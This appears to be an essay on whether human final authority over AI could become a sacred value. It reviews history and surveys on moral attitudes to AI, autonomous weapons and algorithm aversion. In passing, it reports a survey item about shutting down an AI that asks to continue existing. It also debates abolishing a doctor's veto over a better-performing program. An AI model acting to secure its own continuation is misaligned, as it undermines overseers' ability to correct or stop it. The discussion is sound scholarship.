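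**Kingship.** At Reims, bishops anointed the kings of France with oil that a dove had supposedly brought from heaven. Kings of France and England touched people to heal them of scrofula, a disease that causes swellings in the neck. These rites set apart both the king himself and his right to rule. An English statute of 1351 made it treason even to "imagine" the king's death. When a king died, his heir became sacred in turn, which suggests that people revered the office as well as the man, though a living person always represented the office.

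The English executed Charles I in 1649, but belief in sacred kingship survived. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the new government executed several of the men responsible and hanged the corpse of their leader, Oliver Cromwell. Charles II touched more than 90,000 sick people in a ritual meant to heal them. As Durkheim's theory would predict, a sacrilege that the community punished did not destroy the belief.

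Later events did more damage to the sacredness of kings. Parliament offered the throne to new monarchs in 1689 and settled the succession by statute in 1701. George I, who owed his crown to that statute, gave up the royal touch. In France, Louis XV stopped touching the sick in 1739. The revolutionaries executed his successor in 1793, and that same year one of their officials publicly smashed the vial of holy oil at Reims. When Charles X revived the royal touch in 1825, only about 120 sick people came to him, and a revolution removed him five years later.

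It is hard to tell whether belief weakened because the rites lapsed or the other way around. In either case, once a parliament could choose the king for reasons of policy, people could bargain over his right to rule.

**Elections.** In 1789 the French Declaration of the Rights of Man placed sovereignty in the nation. Unlike the cult of Reason, this idea eventually gained a recurring rite, because the law sets a polling day whether or not people feel enthusiastic. It also gained a simple prohibition against buying votes. In eighteenth-century Britain, candidates bought votes fairly openly. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and tightened the law against corruption in 1883, and most people would now find a market in votes repugnant even if buyer and seller both gained.

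Elections are the clearest case of a sacred way to allocate authority, because people defend them without believing that voters choose well. A man may think his neighbours elected a fool and still reject, with outrage, a proposal to let a panel of experts choose next time, without first looking at the experts' record. His attachment to elections does depend partly on results, since he probably also expects them to prevent tyranny.

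In 1670 a London court locked up jurors without food because they would not convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead. A higher court then ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. A century later, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty would last as long as trial by jury remained "sacred and inviolate". He warned against quicker methods of trial, however convenient they seemed at first. Jurors still swear an oath and deliberate in private, and interfering with them is a crime.

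Yet many defendants trade away a jury trial by pleading guilty in return for a lighter sentence. The US Supreme Court noted in 2012 that 97 per cent of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. Lawyers treat the exchange as routine, and few people are outraged by it. Americans can revere the jury while hardly ever using it. In the same way, the public could cherish the transplant doctor's right to overrule the program while the hospital reserved it for a few famous cases.

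### What human final authority would need

Durkheim contradicted himself on whether a sacred value needs ceremony. In 1898 he called symbols, rites, temples and priests the superficial side of religion. By 1912 he thought shared feelings could survive only precariously without symbols, and that believers had to repeat their rites to renew their faith. The history of kings and elections fits his later view better. If that view is right, human final authority over AI would need a visible emblem, a recurring rite, a prohibition anyone can recognize and a community that gathers around it to become sacred.

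| | Kingship | Elections | Jury trial | Human final authority over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem | Crown and holy oil | Ballot | Twelve jurors | Stop button or signature, both weak |
| Recurring rite | Coronation, royal touch | Polling day | Oath and closed deliberation | None established |
| Prohibition | Plotting the king's death | Buying votes | Interfering with jurors | Clear for a few decisions |
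| Community | The king's subjects | Citizens | Citizens who may serve | Scattered supporters |

The stop button is simple enough to draw on a banner, but it represents halting a machine more than a person making a decision. A signature does represent a decision, though it looks the same whether a doctor thought for an hour or signed without reading.

No established public rite celebrates or renews human authority over AI, but one would not be hard to invent. For example, on the first Monday of every month, a hospital's doctors could make every decision before seeing the AI's proposals, then discuss the differences in front of patients and students. This would also keep the doctors in practice, so that their authority was more than ceremonial. But a hospital that introduced the day as a training exercise would probably cancel it in a busy month, which officials would not do with an election.

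A few areas already have a prohibition on giving up human control. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is simple enough for a child to understand. The European Union's requirement of oversight in proportion to risk is much harder to use as a taboo, because a bystander cannot tell when someone has broken it. Breaches are also less visible than in older cases such as vote buying, where someone may witness the payment. When a doctor stops exercising her judgement, the paperwork stays the same. A workable taboo would have to forbid something people can see, such as running a system without a named person who can refuse its proposals.

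The community is the hardest of the four to supply. People do gather to protest against AI, but those who want a program removed from a hospital are not defending the doctor's right to overrule it. Professions and churches already have members, meetings and rites, so they could adopt human authority over AI as a value more easily than a new movement could build these from nothing.

### When people profit from a sacred value

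Durkheim knew that some people used the language of individual rights to disguise their selfishness. He replied that this proved nothing against individualism, just as hypocrites prove nothing against religion. His reasoning is sound, but people who watch others use a sacred value for selfish ends may still come to see it as less sacred.

In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) tested whether people hold a value less sacred after seeing someone use it for self-interest. They ran seven studies with 2,785 participants in all, on values such as environmental protection, patriotism and diversity. In the first six studies, participants who saw a value used this way held it less sacred. In the third and fourth, they were also less willing to donate to causes connected with it, and in the seventh they were less resistant to trading it off.

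These results seem to conflict with the finding that offers of money can harden people's defence of a sacred value. Ruttan and Nordgren explain the difference partly by outrage. An open offer to buy a sacred value shocks people into protecting it, but a company that praises the value to sell its products provokes less outrage, so people don't defend it. People may also conclude from such cases that others normally treat the value this way.

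The studies show changes in individual observers, but years of advertising could change a whole society more or less than that. Communities also have defences that study participants lack, such as rites that remind members what the value is for. Still, the experiments show a danger for human final authority, because many of those most likely to promote it stand to gain from it. *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021) describes how businesses increasingly align themselves with social values, while charities advertise the economic case for their work.

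An AI company could easily do the same by putting "a human always decides" on its brochures to win hospital contracts. A doctors' association could defend the rule during a pay dispute. Either might weaken the rule more than offering the hospital a new ward would, because the hospital's board would at least recognize the ward as a bribe.

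## How far AI has become a moral matter

A company would advertise that "a human always decides" only if it expected customers to care. Many probably would, since many people already hold moral views about AI, though these views aren't always about who decides. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make pictures with a machine would object just as much if a human artist approved every picture. Most of the research measures attitudes of this kind, which concern the technology itself.

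### Moral opposition to the technology

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and their colleagues argue that people resist AI partly on moral grounds, even when it would help them. The working paper has grown from two studies to four since 2025.

The researchers first measured how much moral language appeared in news headlines about AI, using 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 drawn from a large collection of American texts. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, two technologies whose moral opponents psychologists have studied for years. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

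Headlines are only a rough guide to what the public thinks, because editors write them. The moral language in a headline about a student who cheated with a chatbot is directed at the student, so the headline could appear even in a country where everybody liked chatbots. The study shows that AI entered moral news very quickly, but it can't show how many readers object to AI or what they object to.

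The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent. The researchers describe the opponents as few, which is fair for 6 per cent but not for 44.

The surveys tested for three signs of an absolute moral view that Inbar and others had used for genetically modified food: opposing a practice whatever its consequences, opposing it however much of it occurs, and believing it would be wrong everywhere. Most opponents showed all three. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, three of the four applications it covered.

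People often say "never" without meaning it literally, and there is no reason to think that opponents of AI are different. Even if we take every answer at face value, the absolute opponents are a minority, at most 44 per cent of the public for any application. Inzlicht, introducing *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), also calls the people who moralize AI a minority "despite how loud they are".

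The researchers then tested whether people moralize AI as a whole or only particular uses of it. They used structural equation models to check whether a few hidden quantities, called latent factors, could have produced the correlations among many answers. A single factor described the answers best, meaning that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others too. If people had opposed each use for unrelated reasons, such as AI art because it takes work from artists and AI companions because they isolate the lonely, a model with a separate factor for each use would have fit better.

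The paper's most important result for the question of human authority is that a single factor covers AI in art, companionship and law. Someone who cared only about who has the final say should worry about an AI judge but not about an AI companion or a program that paints, neither of which decides anything on its owner's behalf. Most of these opponents therefore seem to be moralizing AI itself.

It is less clear that the moral view came first. Opponents usually gave practical reasons for their position, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggest that a general moral sentiment lies behind these reasons. Gray and Schein would probably answer, as they did about modified food, that people who talk about harm are worried about harm. A latent factor cannot settle this, because it summarizes correlations among answers that people gave at the same time. A general belief that AI companies are reckless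 could also produce a single factor.

The last study is more informative because it measured behaviour. The researchers returned to people from two of the earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. AI use was 42 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who scored higher than five in six of the others.

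So people's moral answers had some connection with their behavior, even when that behavior left them worse off. The gap of up to 19 months also suggests that the attitudes last, which the studies of meat were too short to test. But the task does not prove that moral conviction kept people from using AI. Those who moralize it may also have less practice with it or expect it to grade badly. Avoiding AI is also a poor measure of attachment to human authority, because someone who asks an AI for a grade and then checks it keeps full authority over the grade.

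### The argument over moralizing AI

Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht both worry about what happens when people moralize AI. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) argues that keeping these critics in the discussion is harder than getting AI's supporters to build it responsibly. Inzlicht complains in his introduction that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when somebody praises AI. Zhang's review gives these worries some general support, listing biased thinking, hostility, polarization and collective violence among the effects of moralization. But it also credits moralization with helping to regulate social behaviour and to advance people's own goals.

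One reader of the essay objected that the studies never compared critics with companies, and that it may be even harder to persuade a company to put responsibility before profit. The reply was that companies will have to comply once there is good research and regulation, but that nobody will produce either if the conversation stops. This reply depends on the large assumption that governments will regulate firms that lobby against regulation.

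Another reader thought critics turn to moral language because nobody listens to anything milder. People who raise a moral question about AI and keep getting answers about economics or politics may conclude that only condemnation will get a hearing. A third asked whether moralizing is always wrong, since a general rule against it would itself be a moral rule. Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible and remain open to evidence when they do. Oldemburgo de Mello wants critics to get their facts right, because companies can easily dismiss a critic who has made a mistake. She does not ask critics to give up their moral views.

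In her second essay, she accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. The same question would arise for an absolute rule about human authority. Such a rule would protect the transplant doctor's final say from a company offering a ward in exchange for it, but also from good evidence that the doctor's refusals were killing people.

### Which uses of AI people accept

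We learn little about who should decide from opponents of AI art and AI companions. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of uses, including some in which the AI makes the decision. They asked 589 Americans about 100 applications, half personal and half organizational, 20 of which concerned how people treat AI systems themselves. Each participant judged 12, so each application received about 70 judgements.

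Participants first ticked which of five descriptions fit an AI application: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

To test whether the five qualities could predict these averages, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 of the 100 applications, used it to predict the acceptability of the remaining one, and repeated this for each application. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability. Predictions based on risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent.

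This shows that Americans' collective judgements of AI are orderly and involve more than weighing risks against benefits. People would probably dislike a product they considered dishonest, even if it was safe and useful.

But the formula predicts average ratings, and people disagree a great deal about each application. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, so even a formula that predicted every average perfectly would leave most of that variation unexplained.

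It also does not show that people find a use unacceptable because they see it as dishonest or unnatural. They might dislike it first and then tick every bad quality on the list. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found an application acceptable from those who did not, and gave both groups equal weight when calculating how risky or dishonest it seemed. With these neutral measures, the five qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is respectable for such a strict check but about half the original figure.

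The two sides largely agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). So when survey respondents who see benefits in AI also support it, some of them may see the benefits because they support it.

Of the five qualities, reduced accountability is the closest to human authority. It clearly mattered for organizational uses, where the formula puts an application about one point lower on the seven-point scale if everyone ticked it than if no one did. It made no reliable difference to personal uses. Even for organizational uses, dishonesty and unnaturalness had effects more than twice as large.

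Accountability differs from having the last word, though. The use of AI that people most often said reduced accountability was citing its advice to justify a personal decision. Someone who does that has made the decision but is trying to avoid the blame. Conversely, an organization can blame an employee for a decision she had no power to stop.

The questions about treating AI systems well or badly are more relevant to authority. Participants mostly accepted an organization shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (an average rating of 5.24), as well as respecting an AI's preferences about how people address it (4.83). Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people will be polite to AI but still regard it as a tool under human control. They cite a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, in which 85 per cent of Americans said that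 AIs should remain subservient to humans, although 71 per cent thought that sentient AIs deserved respect.

These answers suggest that people largely take human authority for granted, but they don't show that people moralize it. Someone can think it acceptable to switch off a machine without thinking it wrong to leave it running.

Experience may weaken any moral objection to AI. People who had used AI more found it somewhat more acceptable, both overall and in nearly every individual application. That could also be because people tend to use things they already approve of. One of the five most familiar uses was customer service without any human involvement, so Americans already know at least one ordinary setting in which no human makes the final decision.

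### Machines that kill without a human decision

The clearest evidence about human authority comes from military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

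Respondents also said how far they agreed that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control. This statement is about authority, and it covers decisions about liver transplants as well as missile strikes, though people who had just read about military AI were probably thinking of weapons. The table shows average answers, all on seven-point scales.

| Country | Appropriate for AI to suggest attack options during combat | Appropriate for AI to destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
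|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, the system that kills without a human decision was the least accepted of the six uses, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) So people in most countries agreed, on average, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, but also leaned slightly towards approving of a machine that appears to do so.

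The wording explains part of this. The survey described a defensive system, and some people may have pictured it shooting down drones. Others may have thought that an officer switching the system on counted as human control. The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 904 people responded to the statement about life and death, but only 674 rated the autonomous system. Across the nine countries, those who declined to judge any of the six uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy. Still, many respondents must have agreed with the principle without applying it to the system described.

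To measure principled opposition, Jungherr and colleagues combined the statement about human control with two others, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. These two are objections to a kind of weapon, so the measure mixes opposition to a technology with attachment to human authority. According to the separate averages in the appendix, people in all nine countries agreed more with the statement about human control than with either of the other two. The gap was widest in the United States, where the statement about control averaged 6.05 and the others 5.16 and 5.15. Some Americans evidently think that a human must control decisions to kill without thinking that autonomous weapons are immoral in themselves.

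The researchers then tested how well this principled opposition predicted support for military AI, holding constant people's other attitudes, age, gender, education and country. Respondents one standard deviation more opposed than average scored 0.02 of a point lower on support for the six uses taken together, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.17 of a point lower on support for the autonomous system alone. Seeing AI as beneficial to society was a much stronger predictor in both cases, adding 0.63 and 0.74 of a point.

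These figures are consistent with people caring about human control, because a value that nearly everyone holds explains few differences between people. Almost everybody thinks murder is wrong, for instance, so their views on murder would hardly predict how they vote. The figures do show that objecting to killer robots doesn't lead people to oppose military AI as a whole. They apply the moral objection narrowly, to the case where no human decides, as we would expect if they were attached to human authority.

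People who saw more risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, including the use of the autonomous system, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to support it less. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Or some people may think AI is important and rate both its risks and its benefits highly. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but either way, people who are alarmed by AI do not necessarily want to keep a human in charge of it.

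### Whether any of these attitudes is sacred

None of the three studies shows that people hold human authority over AI sacred. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues ask the right kind of question, whether any benefit would change a person's mind, but they ask it about AI rather than human authority over it. Jungherr and colleagues ask about human control but offer nothing in exchange for giving it up. They cite research by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that some opponents of autonomous weapons object on moral grounds while others care about how well the weapons work. Jungherr and colleagues could have helped to separate these two groups by telling respondents that the autonomous system would kill fewer civilians.

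The closest thing to a test of whether people hold the human decision sacred is a comparison of the table's first two columns. In the first, an AI suggests attacks and leaves the choice to people. In the second, it acts alone. If most respondents held the human decision sacred, support should collapse in the second column. The drop ranges from 0.22 of a point in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. The two descriptions also differ in other ways, especially in that only the second is explicitly defensive, so these figures may understate how much people value human control. But they look much more like a preference or a moderate conviction than a refusal to bargain.

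Averages can hide a determined minority. In Britain, Germany and the United States, opinions varied more about the autonomous system than about any other use, and some of the people who rejected it outright may hold the human decision sacred. The 42 per cent drop in AI use could hide a similar group, because it might come from many people using AI a little less or from a few refusing to use it at all. To find out whether these people hold a sacred value, researchers would have to offer them something in exchange for giving it up and see whether the offer insulted them.

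Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a value that a whole society holds sacred. Almost nobody in Eriksson and colleagues' survey was willing to let an AI decide on a launch; the average response was 1.31 on a scale that starts at 1. However, only 8 per cent of participants saw any benefit in it, so most gave up nothing they valued by refusing. The transplant case is harder, because it is easy to imagine the patients the program would save.

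## Which existing moral concerns human authority could draw on

Most people agree that a machine should never decide on life and death without human control, and hardly anyone would let an AI system launch nuclear weapons. We can't tell from these views which moral principle, if any, people have in mind. The principle matters because human final authority is more likely to become a moral matter by piggybacking on something people already believe than by moral expansion. It could draw on five existing concerns: harm, disgust at what seems unnatural, dignity, accountability and self-government.

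All five concerns can favour leaving the decision to a person when she decides better than the AI system. But an unconditional rule also has to hold when she decides worse, as in the hypothetical hospital, where two more patients in every hundred would live if nobody could overrule the AI system.

### Harm, and how the argument reverses

The argument from harm has three steps.

1. It is wrong to expose people to serious harm that we could prevent.
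2. AI systems make harmful mistakes, and a person with the last word prevents more harm than she causes.
3. So it is wrong to let an AI system decide alone.

Harm has the best record of turning neutral practices into moral matters, and critics of AI can cite real cases. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka describes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. It overestimated the risk more often for black offenders and underestimated it more often for white offenders, though the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms. But COMPAS is a poor example for the second premise. It was meant to be only one of several aids, and leaving the sentencing to human judges evidently did not prevent the harm.

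The argument reverses once the program becomes good enough. Suppose the transplant doctor refuses ten of every hundred proposals. Three of her refusals save a patient who would otherwise have died, five lead to the death of a patient who would otherwise have lived, and two make no difference. Two more patients therefore die than if she had no veto. The first premise still holds, but the second is now false because the person with the last word causes more harm than she prevents, so it is wrong to let her overrule the program. People who opposed delegation because it killed patients now have a moral reason to abolish the veto, and the more they cared about the deaths, the stronger that reason is.

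Her defenders could try to keep the three good refusals and avoid the five bad ones, perhaps by letting her overrule the program only for children, if she does better with them. But the hospital would have to keep checking her record, and her authority would shrink as the program improved. They could also argue that averages miss rare disasters. A program that does slightly better in ordinary years might have a fault that kills forty patients in a week unless a doctor can stop it. This is a good reason to keep a veto over a system that nobody fully understands, but it still depends on a prediction about which arrangement will kill fewer people, and that prediction could be wrong.

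Campaigners against smoking never had this problem, because nobody discovered that second-hand smoke was good for bystanders.

### What people object to when a machine decides

Early experiments suggested that people often don't accept a machine that decides as well as a person does, although they should if harm were their only concern. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. According to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), it persisted even when the machines' decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray attributed it to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Having a human oversee the machine reduced the aversion somewhat.

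In 2022, Dietvorst and Bartels proposed another explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They thought people expect an algorithm to pick whichever option should produce the most of some measured outcome, and dislike moral decisions being made that way. In one study, 706 participants imagined that their health insurer had begun using an algorithm for one of seven decisions. Their average likelihood of switching insurers was 3.38 out of 5 if the algorithm decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine, but 1.81 if it decided who should receive advertisements.

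Two further studies, with 201 and 405 participants, come closer to ruling out harm as the reason. Participants read that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. They then said which they would prefer to make decisions such as who gets a shop coupon or whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. The more they considered a decision a moral matter, the more they preferred the person.

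In the last study, 1,605 people read that either a new employee or a new algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covered. Half also read that the company would train the new decision-maker to maximize measurable outcomes. The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision-maker | Training not mentioned | Company trains it to maximize |
|---|---|---|
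| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The gap between the algorithm and the employee fell from 0.81 to 0.42 when both maximized, so dislike of maximizing seems to explain about half of it. The rest might reflect a wish for a human to decide or, as Dietvorst and Bartels suggest, a belief that even an employee trained to maximize will respect moral rules.

In a laboratory experiment in early 2020, researchers tested whether people want a human to decide or just want someone who can make exceptions. Students worked in pairs on a tedious computer task, and the computer then doubled one partner's earnings at random, which left room for disagreement about a fair split. Other participants had already proposed rules for dividing the money, and the computer had drawn one. Before starting the task, each of the 60 workers could pay ten cents to choose who would apply the rule. Of these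 workers, 55 per cent chose a person who was free to replace the rule, 18 per cent chose a computer that applied it automatically, and 27 per cent expressed no preference.

In a second study, with 58 workers, the person would lose his whole ten-euro fee if he replaced the rule. Only 14 per cent of workers now chose him, 19 per cent chose the computer, and 67 per cent had no preference. The workers apparently valued the power to make an exception, and saw little difference between a machine and a human who would lose his fee by using that power. This is encouraging for human final authority, which is a power to refuse or reverse, and discouraging for any rule that merely requires a signature. But the sums were small, and some workers may have just hoped for leniency. Those workers would mostly have been disappointed, because only five of the 35 people with the power to change the rule used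 it, and all five went back to the rule they had originally proposed.

All these experiments predate ChatGPT. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update, although the AI system in the study was fictional. Participants were 302 Americans, who rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes if put in charge of a clothing company's labour practices, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 34.5 when the job was to decide the company's moral rules, and 46.9 when it was only to enforce outside rules the company had already adopted. Participants on average favoured the human in both cases, but only slightly when the rules already existed. So a hospital that described the allocation of livers as applying the health ministry's criteria might persuade people that the doctor had no moral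 decision left to make.

### Disgust and unnaturalness

Someone who objects on these grounds believes it is wrong for a machine to decide which human beings live, because that violates the natural order. They may feel this before they have reasons for it. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, seeming unnatural counted heavily against an organization's use of AI. In Royzman and colleagues' work, the absolute opponents of genetically modified food tended to be people who find strange events creepy. A program that chooses between two dying people could easily seem creepy too.

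The objection does not depend on how well the program chooses, so it applies in every case for as long as people feel it. That feeling may fade, since most people have got used to transplanting livers from dead donors, which is also unnatural.

Disgust is also directed at the use of AI itself, whether or not a human has authority over it. A patient who finds it creepy that a program ranks the dying will hardly feel better because a doctor can overrule it. Her disgust gives her a reason to want the program out of the hospital, but not to defend the doctor's authority over it.

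### Dignity when the verdict is the same

Susienka defends having humans make high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She does not claim that humans decide better. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are human moral agents.
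2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. She has to endorse the decision as her own, knowing what it will mean for that particular individual.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight, because it cannot take moral responsibility and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So handing such a decision to an AI system degrades the individual concerned, even if human experts would have reached the same verdict.

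She adds that people who hand over these decisions degrade themselves too, because they let their own capacity for moral judgement decline.

In the transplant case, suppose the program gives the only liver to Anna, Boris dies, and the doctor would have made the same choice. On this argument, the hospital still wronged Boris if the program decided alone, because nobody considered his case and took responsibility for refusing him. Many people would understand the complaint. Boris's widow might want to speak to whoever decided, but the hospital could only show her a score.

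The argument is harder to accept when the doctor and the program reach different decisions. Two in every hundred patients now die because of a human decision. The average patient on the waiting list has a better chance with the program, and most might choose it if the hospital asked them. If so, insisting on a doctor for the sake of their dignity would override their wishes, which is hard to reconcile with respecting them as moral agents.

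Susienka accepts part of this objection. She would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because human judges had treated people like them unfairly. She also thinks AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but that society should admit what it loses by using it. In Tetlock's terms, she treats the choice as a tragic trade-off, in which other values sometimes outweigh dignity.

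Dignity in this sense also requires more than final authority. If a doctor can refuse any of an AI's proposals but approves 99 out of 100 without thinking about the patients, she bears the weight of only the one decision she considered. For similar reasons, Susienka doubts that the power to override the AI is enough, and she expects people to use it rarely. The doctor still needs that power, because she can hardly take responsibility for a decision she could not have changed.

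She also objects, less convincingly, that an AI system judges people by statistics about others who resemble them. Doctors do the same when they estimate how long a transplanted liver will last, so her objection has to be about who takes responsibility for using the statistics.

Dignity has an advantage as a basis for human authority because many people already treat the human person as sacred, as Durkheim observed. There is less evidence that they connect this sacredness with whether a human or an AI decides. The best evidence comes from the participants who preferred a human for moral decisions even though the algorithm was equally accurate. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to explain their answers, 52 per cent of those considering who should set the moral rules wrote that moral situations need a human because such situations are emotional, subjective or complex. That is close to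 Susienka's view, but it could also mean that they expected the AI to choose badly.

### Accountability

Accountability concerns who has to answer for a decision, especially a mistaken one. The argument is that anyone with power over other people's lives must be able to explain a decision, take the blame and make amends. An AI system cannot do this in any way that would satisfy a victim, so a person must make the final decision.

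The conclusion does not follow, because accountability requires somebody to answer for a decision, and that need not be the person who made it. A dog cannot answer for biting a child, so the law can hold its owner responsible, although the owner did not decide that it should bite. A parliament could likewise make a hospital liable for everything its program decides. Victims would then have someone to blame and to pay them compensation, even if nobody could overrule the program.

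Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee accountability either. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warned that human overseers could become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Feier and colleagues (2021) in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated the task to a machine rather than a human. The study is good evidence that delegating to machines weakens accountability, but stricter liability might be as good a remedy as a human veto.

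People who worry about the abuse of power may even prefer an AI. In four experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues described a company that had put either an AI system or a human in charge of upholding its ethical standards. Participants who read about the AI thought better of the company. In the experiment about a bank, with 299 participants, those who read about the AI gave the bank an average rating of 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who read about the human. Participants were also more suspicious of the human's motives.

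The researchers think this suspicion explains the AI's advantage, but their planned test did not confirm it. When they told participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit before ethics, the AI's advantage stayed almost exactly the same. Someone who fears that doctors favour their friends might still reasonably prefer a program, because it has no friends to favour.

Accountability matters just as much when the doctor makes worse decisions than the program, but it never requires her to make the final decision.

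### Self-government

The premise of self-government is that the members of a community should make the decisions that bind it, or at least choose and remove the people who do. If an AI system makes those decisions, the members no longer govern themselves, however wise the decisions are, so people must keep the final say. Many people already use this argument to defend elections against government by experts, and an AI system's excellent record should not change their minds.

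Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought every adult has to take part in forming the values people live by together. She fears that citizens who let AI work out their preferences and act on them would stop feeling responsible for their society. She also gives a reason to keep people involved in individual cases. A human judge who has to pass a sentence may begin to wonder whether the law is just, even if an AI judge would pass the same sentence.

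The main difficulty is that a community can govern itself by choosing to delegate. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and voters might let AI systems do much more. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. If they voted for this, stopping them in the name of self-government would be odd. A democrat can answer that voters may delegate a power only if they keep the ability to take it back, just as they may not vote to cancel all later elections.

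This answer protects human authority in every case, because citizens must always be able to withdraw the program and the hospital must still have people who could do the job without it. But it doesn't require that the transplant doctor be able to refuse each of the program's proposals. She is not the patients' elected representative, and someone who cares about self-government might prefer to have parliament set the criteria and the program apply them.

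### What people accept in exchange for control

These concerns will protect human authority only if people act on them even when they could gain by yielding it. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had participants choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option either left participants the final say or took it away, and its promised benefit was either larger or smaller. The paper gives a total of 841 participants, but the samples it describes for its three experiments add up to 631.

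In the first experiment, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent. The return offered by the algorithm explained about 26 per cent of the variation in their preferences, and the return offered by the expert about 20 per cent. Control explained at most 2 per cent for either. When another 210 people invested a real pound, control had no significant effect.

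The result was different for dating. Participants imagined that the expert or the algorithm would find them a romantic match with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. Control explained 13 to 15 per cent of the variation, more than accuracy did. Investing a pound and going on a date are hardly moral decisions, and people who give up control over their own money do not wrong anyone. But the experiments suggest that people do not value having the final say for its own sake in every setting, and that they are more likely to insist on it when the decision involves something else they care about.

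Hüholt and Szech asked participants to choose between funding a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven children, and paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Some participants could delegate this moral choice to an AI, and others could delegate it to a fellow participant. In the first study, of 800 people, 17 per cent of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75 per cent of those offered a human. In the second, of about 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

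Most people still decided for themselves, and the human delegate was a stranger with no special expertise. Even so, these results conflict with the aversion that Bigman and Gray found. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people judge AI differently when they have to make the decision themselves and want to be rid of the responsibility. In the second study, 41 per cent of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy.

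Participants also rated AI's moral abilities higher when they could delegate to it and the decision was real. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.81 when an AI was available and the donation was real, and 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. Among participants who could only delegate to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers think people talked themselves into trusting the AI so they could hand over the decision with a clear conscience. The effect is small, and a real decision may have made people think harder about what AI can do. But participants were assigned to conditions at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect opinions they already held.

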